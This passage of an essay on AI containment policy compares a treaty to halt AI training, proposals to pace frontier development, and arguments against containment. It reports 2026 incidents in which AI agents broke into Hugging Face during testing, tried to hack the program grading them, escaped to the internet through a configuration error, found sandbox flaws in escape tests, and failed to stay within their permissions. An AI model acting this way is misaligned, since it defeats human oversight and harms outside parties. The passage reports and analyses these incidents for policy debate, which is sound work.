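| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

Someone with 16 hidden chips would need two years to reach the banned level, but with 1,000 it would take less than two weeks, and inspectors might not find the 1,000 chips.

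**Tracking new chips.** Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. These controls are feasible because several stages of chip production have so few suppliers that controlling those stages controls the whole process. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them.

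A limit on compute would weaken every year if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen chips could complete the smaller run in a week without anyone's permission. Governments would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would continue. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits working.

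The United States and China would give each other's inspectors continuous access to declared data centres. Either government could also ask to inspect a suspicious site elsewhere, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council acts only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement offers asylum. A refusal would look like an admission of guilt, which might deter some.

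Members could punish violations with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. Such threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

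No government is ready to sign the full agreement, so Scher and colleagues sketch one way to build up to it. The American and Chinese heads of state would first issue a joint declaration, and their governments would start tracking chips. Next, they would set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test the inspection methods before bringing the full agreement into force.

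This order makes sense in Grace's game, where each side needs evidence about the other before it can safely stop. But developers could keep training larger models throughout the early stages. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring becomes harder as AI improves and chips spread.

### Blocked means and surviving motives

The draft agreement would mainly block the means of building superintelligence. Investors would still want the profits, armies would still want the advantage, and researchers would still find the problem interesting. The agreement would change some incentives, since inspection would reduce the fear that a rival is secretly racing, and members would keep access to chips that outsiders could not buy. But superintelligence might also become more tempting to pursue, because a country that broke the agreement would be racing against rivals who had stopped.

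The agreement also leaves most of the hardware intact. At the rates in the table, a government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version that would dismantle both the chips and the industry that makes them. A country that suddenly abandoned its promise of restraint might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided that keeping the benefits of existing AI justified the shorter warning time, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

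They acknowledge that the plan could fail because, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger, but the draft offers no way to persuade them, so the plan depends on governments already being convinced.

Another weakness is the assumption that advanced AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips. Researchers might find a different approach that needs far fewer, and a small group working on one with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect. Secret government data centres are a further danger. Scher and colleagues doubt that large ones existed when they wrote, but think governments might build them once they recognise what superintelligence could do for them.

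The plan also depends on stopping development before models become dangerous to run. In August 2025, its authors judged that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so it made sense to focus on training. If a finished model can do serious harm or carry out AI research, inspectors have to monitor what people use it for, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. Models have already become dangerous to run in at least one field. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, the campaigner Andrea Miotti notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. A ban on new training would not restrict the use of models that were already finished.

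### Where to draw the line

Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop well short of superintelligence. They hope to prevent even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks, if it could automate AI research. Since nobody knows how much training such an AI would need, they set their limit below the best models of 2025.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable and proposes a way to keep anyone from building it. His proposal would rule out even systems that match people without surpassing them, so companies would have to give up more than under a ban on superintelligence alone. When world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026,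 Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, draws the line later, at superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, his September 2026 article for TIME, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, from the same month, defines the target of the ban as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. He would allow other AI, including for defence. He rejects pacing because reaching superintelligence more slowly would not remove the threat of extinction. Like Scher and colleagues, he wants a domestic ban combined with international agreements and deterrence abroad.

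Miotti's line has political advantages. A government could accept it without giving up the military and commercial uses of AI it already values, and a politician can explain it in a sentence. But it is hard to enforce as it stands, because an inspector cannot tell whether an unfinished system will be beyond human control, and by the time anyone finds out it may be too late. Scher and colleagues deal with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits they propose without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A ban like Miotti's would need a similar rule, based on a limit that inspectors can measure. A higher limit would let governments keep more useful AI but give them less warning if someone decided to cross it.

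## The view that development can be slowed without being stopped

Slowing AI development, which its supporters usually call pacing, requires less of everyone than a halt does, and a country that slows slightly while its rival doesn't falls only a little behind. The drawback is that slowing slightly may gain only a little time.

### Amodei's case

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, is one of the leaders in the race he wants to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that if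 slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two, and they spent it on making AI systems behave as intended, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. In July, OpenAI tested how well a group of its AI agents could exploit software flaws, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

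He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

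Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a company can report a broken promise but cannot punish the company for it.

### A speed limit between states

Amodei divides the third step into four levels of agreement, which Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists from the easiest to the hardest:

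1. Governments ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

His boldest claim, about the third level, is that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" development "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer. He compares this slowdown to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

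Two later analyses support him on how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) says that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack thinks this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months because, as AI does more of the research, extra compute increasingly does the work of extra researchers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less of that work to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

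This makes a modest slowdown look manageable. A long one is riskier because it gives a follower time to develop its own methods, and because the American advantage in compute depends partly on keeping chips from China. Amodei wants those export controls tightened. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that he is asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader can pause while the country behind sprints. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to fear catastrophe more, but taking away its chips does not end it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

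The comparison with missiles is also imperfect. Satellites could count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions. A limit on the speed of AI development would therefore need a kind of inspection that the missile treaties did not.

### Suleyman's programme and Carlsmith's brakes

Suleyman and Bhaskar reached a similar position three years earlier. In the ten steps at the end of *The Coming Wave*, they first propose a much larger programme of safety research, along with audits of AI systems. They would use choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time. They want critics of the technology to help build it, companies to combine profit with a social purpose, and governments to regulate technology and tax it differently. The remaining steps are international treaties, a culture in which developers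 openly admit their failures, public movements that press for change, and an effort to make the other nine steps work together.

Only some of these steps act on incentives. Taxes and licences could outweigh the rewards of moving fast, while controlling choke points blocks the means of doing so. More safety research gives developers better tools but doesn't change their reasons for hurrying. The programme is broader than Amodei's but less definite about pace, since it has no rule for when a company should wait.

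In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safety depends partly on being able to hold capabilities back, because safety work takes time even if AI does most of it. Ruling out a slowdown while admitting that humanity might need one to survive means, in effect, that in that case "our plan is to die". He wants governments to build the ability to slow AI development now, so they can use it if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This argument should appeal even to people who expect AI to turn out well, because having that ability without using it sacrifices much less than halting development.

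He is more doubtful about how restraint would work in practice. Like Scher and colleagues, he expects better algorithms to weaken any limit on chips, and he notes that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than chips. Restraint might also concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or give authoritarian states an advantage. A badly judged attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress held back for years might then arrive all at once, before society had adapted to it.

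Carlsmith distinguishes red-lighting, which means halting all further progress, from green-lighting, which means approving the next step once it is safe. Pacing, or slowing development without stopping it, requires both. An international body that approves new systems has to judge whether they are safe, and it may be unable to do so unless countries share algorithms they would rather keep secret. This makes pacing harder to administer than a halt, although it is easier to persuade a government to accept it.

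### What a waiting period would buy

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules that keep capabilities in balance with safety. To enforce the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, but could still use it for safety work.

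An invented example shows how the wait would act. Suppose every new model takes 120 days of work at today's speed, and each model that researchers may use doubles their speed. During a waiting period, they carry on with the older models. The company would then finish its models on these days:

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second model | 180 | 187 | 218 |
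| Third model | 210 | 224 | 278 |
| Fourth model | 225 | 246 | 315 |

The fourth model arrives three weeks late with the short wait and three months late with the long one. If the models did not help researchers, neither wait would delay anything. The rule therefore slows the feedback loop without slowing ordinary research. It also gives people more time to study each model before its successor appears.

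The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, introduced in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain and generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

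For the fifth element, Amodei would let regulators block a model that crosses a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He gives no thresholds. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than capabilities. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes another option, in which outside assessors enforce a limit on risk itself, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would still run a total risk of about 11%, since 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11.

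There are so many versions of pacing that people can support the idea without agreeing on a specific one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the details in advance, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much slowing is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped together. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether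 he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and complains that he never explains why he is confident that AI can be built safely. Much of the argument for pacing depends on that belief, because delays of a few months are worthwhile if making AI safe takes only another year or two, but hardly matter if it takes twenty.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. Under the new version of the policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, the size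 of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the later stage of training that prepares its newest models for release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

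In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. To test its repairs, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that could let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

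OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. Shelving it was more expensive than an 11-day pause because OpenAI gave up a product.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

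Anthropic went further in November, delaying the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its work on alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company would also try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. The article adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them.

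Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He and Amodei are measuring different things, since a late model can lose a company customers even if the knowledge needed to build dangerous AI accumulates almost as fast as before. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the two stages of automation by about two and four weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement.

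### Incidents and incentives

OpenAI paused its work in response to incidents. It ended the September pause once it had repaired particular faults, and the competition for customers and prestige continued as before. Even so, these pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its most important work at short notice and survive. Anthropic's November delay was not prompted by an incident, but it didn't change its rivals' incentives either, except by giving them six weeks to catch up.

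The embedded evaluators have the best chance of removing an incentive, because they could reassure each company that its rivals were keeping to a limit. But there is no common limit for them to check yet. The companies are also withholding some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi. And the evaluators may not be fully independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

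Amodei believes that companies can also benefit from behaving well. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" gives companies a real incentive to adopt safety practices, at least while skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. He admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. It also rewards practices that recruits can see and admire, which may not include developing AI more slowly.

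Financial incentives work against slowing development. OpenAI said in September that it would put off going public this year while it continued its safety efforts, which delays demands from new shareholders. Anthropic went public on 19 November. Karpf had complained two months earlier that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI but not concerned enough to delay its public offering.

A law with penalties would change the incentives of every American company at once. Amodei himself says that self-regulation is insufficient, because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, because Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. But Amodei's November essay offered only an early outline of a law, and some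 legislators already wanted a stricter one. Congressman Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Incumbents and antitrust

Many critics suspect that slowing AI development favors the companies already ahead. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would create an AI cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would decide how fast everyone may develop AI. Trump took the opposite view and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire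 regulation and use it for their own benefit.

Amodei replies that his proposed law would apply only to frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone. That answers the complaint about the cost of paperwork, provided the boundary stays where he puts it. Whether the rest of the complaint holds depends on the rule. A waiting period for the most capable models mainly burdens the leaders and lets others catch up, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. A limit that the leaders negotiated among themselves could instead preserve the present ranking. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, as Karpf (2026) is willing to grant in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that does not make his company the right judge of its own limits. Karpf notes that the company is winning the race.

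A joint promise to develop AI more slowly might ease the race, but it could look like an agreement to restrict output, which competition law generally forbids among rivals. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver so that competing companies could discuss limits on pace. Gomez opposes the waiver, saying that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company does not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety.

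Altman is right about measures that a company takes alone, such as stronger security or a delayed release. But a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, which is why Anthropic's February policy made pausing depend on having a lead. If the government set the pace by law, companies would not need a private agreement or a waiver, and the limit would also bind those that refused to cooperate. This last reason is why Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. He wants them to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time to pass and AI is advancing quickly.

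## The view that containment would do more harm than good

The critics who call pacing a cartel worry about its effect on the market. Others fear that containment would do worse damage by giving governments too much power, leaving society dependent on a few companies, or letting people die whom better AI could have saved. Some of them also doubt that AI is as dangerous as its opponents believe, but their objections do not depend on that doubt.

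### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom, who proposed the completion conjecture, supplied much of the argument that containment needs intrusive power, although he does not oppose containment. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks it is luck that nobody has drawn one yet, and a ball cannot be put back once drawn.

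He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been so easy to make that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but never all of them. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

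Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Civilisation counts as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

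Milder measures would not be enough against every black ball. Secrecy fails once somebody rediscovers the idea, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of such people might reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5% or 10%, because a handful could still be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence would require policing that can intercept almost anyone, and global governance strong enough to bind states. He imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. It might have to exist before a dangerous discovery, since nobody could build it in the days afterwards.

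Bostrom does not say that this would be worth it. He warns that the same system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government that fell under a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Suleyman and Bhaskar share this fear in *The Coming Wave*. They expect that a catastrophe, or the fear of one, would push governments towards mass surveillance, and that people would accept a dystopia to escape disaster. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that some possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, but disputes that worldwide state surveillance would help.

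### How many places to watch

The more places inspectors must watch, the more intrusive containment has to be. Bostrom himself says that restricting materials and equipment works well when they are scarce. In biology, for example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own DNA synthesis machine. Training a frontier AI model is currently more like enriching uranium than like collecting glass, because it takes a very large number of chips that few companies can make. Inspectors would therefore have to enter data centres but not people's homes.

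The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests alone because other countries could not detect them from a distance. AI training can't be detected from a distance either, so inspectors would have to enter the facilities where it happens to enforce a limit on it. This would burden companies and governments more than the treaty did, though most citizens would hardly notice.

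This reply holds only while dangerous AI requires large sites. The hypothetical training run described earlier used 40,000 chips for about three months. If better methods keep cutting the compute required by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in five years the same result would take 40,000 ÷ 3⁵, or about 165 chips, running for the same length of time. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find. Similarly, Bostrom wants physicists not to pursue laser enrichment of uranium because it would allow smaller plants, which are easier to hide.

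Copies of finished models are even harder to police. If someone publishes the weights of a model that can help its user kill millions, policing it would mean watching everyone with suitable hardware, and Bostrom's tags begin to look relevant. The surveillance objection is therefore fairly weak against an early limit on large training runs, but much stronger against an attempt to regain control after dangerous models have spread.

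Surveillance of citizens does little to stop governments from racing one another. Bostrom thinks better domestic surveillance could even make wars between states worse, as the modern state's power to tax and conscript did. Restraining states requires global governance, and whoever enforces the limits could become too powerful.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to limiting who may have powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation and which includes export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They worry more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping control.

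On this view, nonproliferation makes society brittle. If thousands of applications rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every application built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the access that deep safety research needs. And a government that has relied on keeping AI scarce may have no other defence if someone steals a model's weights.

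Critics of containment prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who never use AI. To defend against cyberattacks, the critics recommend paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power companies find flaws in their own systems. Programs that detect software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made them standard tools.

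In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor add that enforcement would escalate. They estimate that the models anyone can obtain are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to restrict open weights, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Nuclear controls, by contrast, could target enriched uranium. They also note that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

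That history is a fair reason to be wary of overreacting, but encryption mostly protects its users, so its spread made them safer. Whether the spread of AI does the same depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, which may differ between fields. For example, a hospital with the staff to do it can repair its software in a day, but nobody can repair the human body's weakness to a new virus that quickly.

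### After the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack posed a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in a 2025 essay, that companies would not trust a system with important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during testing, before any customer had to decide whether to trust them.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They now think AI may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, and that this is likely enough to justify urgent action.

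They still regard the incidents as mainly a failure of security. They argue that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They would "pace the frontier" with standards for how companies organise their safety work, a much less demanding measure than Amodei's waiting period. They also find the timing somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from able to cause serious harm.

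This reassurance depends on later systems also misbehaving in ways people notice before they become dangerous. The early incidents are consistent with this but cannot establish it, because an agent that successfully hid its misbehaviour would not appear in the record.

### The case for open weights

Narayanan and Kapoor support publishing model weights as a way to build resilience. Open models let researchers outside the leading companies study AI's risks, give defenders everywhere the same tools as attackers, and keep a few companies from controlling what everyone else builds on. They recommend judging open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds to what people can already do with closed models and the internet. Critics often point out that a terrorist could use open weights, but if instructions for a weapon are already online, a model that repeats them adds little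 risk.

The marginal risk is low for most models, but it could be large for the first model that can guide a novice through the steps that instructions leave out. It also depends on what else is available. Each developer can argue that its slightly better model adds little to those already published, until a series of small releases leads to a model that nobody would have published in one step.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that closed models make it easier to monitor how people use AI, and that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were possible. They still suggest promoting open models cautiously, while being ready to change course. That is reasonable advice for policies a government can cancel, such as a grant programme or a tax, but it is much less reassuring for open weights, because changing course would not bring back the copies people had already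 downloaded.

### Combining resilience with restraint

Most measures for resilience do not conflict with restraint. A government can screen DNA orders, repair hospital software and protect whistleblowers whether or not it also limits training. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. The two approaches depend on each other to some extent, since defenders need time to strengthen defences, and a delay achieves little if they don't use it.

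The combination works if the restraint is temporary or applies to everyone. If a limit on new frontier models binds every developer, existing models, including open ones, can compete as before. The limit does not give a few companies exclusive use of more powerful models, although it may protect their present position. Export controls and licences are more vulnerable to the objection because they let some parties advance while holding others back.

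The main conflict is over open release of the most capable models, and a compromise on DNA screening would not resolve it. People who think superintelligence is possible and dangerous have to oppose open release at some level of capability, while those who think concentrated power is the greater danger have to support it or find another way to share control.

### Deaths from delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. Considering only the good of people who already exist, he finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using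 it fully.

A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people whenever it happened. A year of delay then costs 60 million lives, and it saves 8 billion multiplied by the reduction in risk. The two are equal when the reduction is

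60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

Delay is worthwhile as long as the next year removes more risk than that. Now suppose that the risk today is 20%, so that launching immediately would cause 1.6 billion deaths on average, and that safety work during a delay cuts the risk in half at regular intervals:

| Time for safety work to halve the risk | Risk removed in first year (points) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Average deaths, including those during the delay |
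|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.9 | 6 years | 2.5% | 0.6 billion |
| 5 years | 2.6 | 9 years | 5.7% | 1.0 billion |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 9 years | 10.7% | 1.4 billion |
| 20 years | 0.7 | None | 20% | 1.6 billion |

The people in the second and last rows agree on the present danger, the value of AI and the ethics. They differ only about how fast safety research works, but that difference means one group should wait nine years and the other should launch today. A pause without useful safety work would be worse than no pause, and Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

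The length of delay that can be justified also depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how high the starting risk is. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 points, and even the last row would justify waiting more than sixty years. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If a takeover killed everyone, which it might not, a 50% risk would justify a delay of about 24 years in the last row. If the total risk were below 0.75%, no delay could be justified.

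The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if a catastrophe happened. Including them would make much smaller reductions in risk worth waiting for. Bostrom acknowledges this omission in his introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and notes that other factors would have to be considered before deciding which timing is best. This did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

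How much risk is acceptable also depends on who decides. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An elderly ruler or company founder who hopes AI will cure ageing has a personal reason to hurry that a child does not share.

### What existing models can still provide

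Defenders of a halt reply that people could keep the AI they already have, as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption supports this reply, though they didn't intend it to. If hospitals and firms need years to reorganise their work around a new technology, much of the benefit of today's models is still to come, and people would lose less from a halt on new models during those years than the pace of AI improvement suggests.

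That is a good answer to anyone who mainly wants better diagnosis or higher productivity over the next few years, but not to Bostrom, because the benefits in his argument come from a superintelligence that does not exist yet. For him, whether to wait still depends on how much risk each year of waiting removes.

A halt that left existing models in use would also be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to keep checking the data centres that run them for as long as the halt lasted.

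## What earlier cases of restraint show

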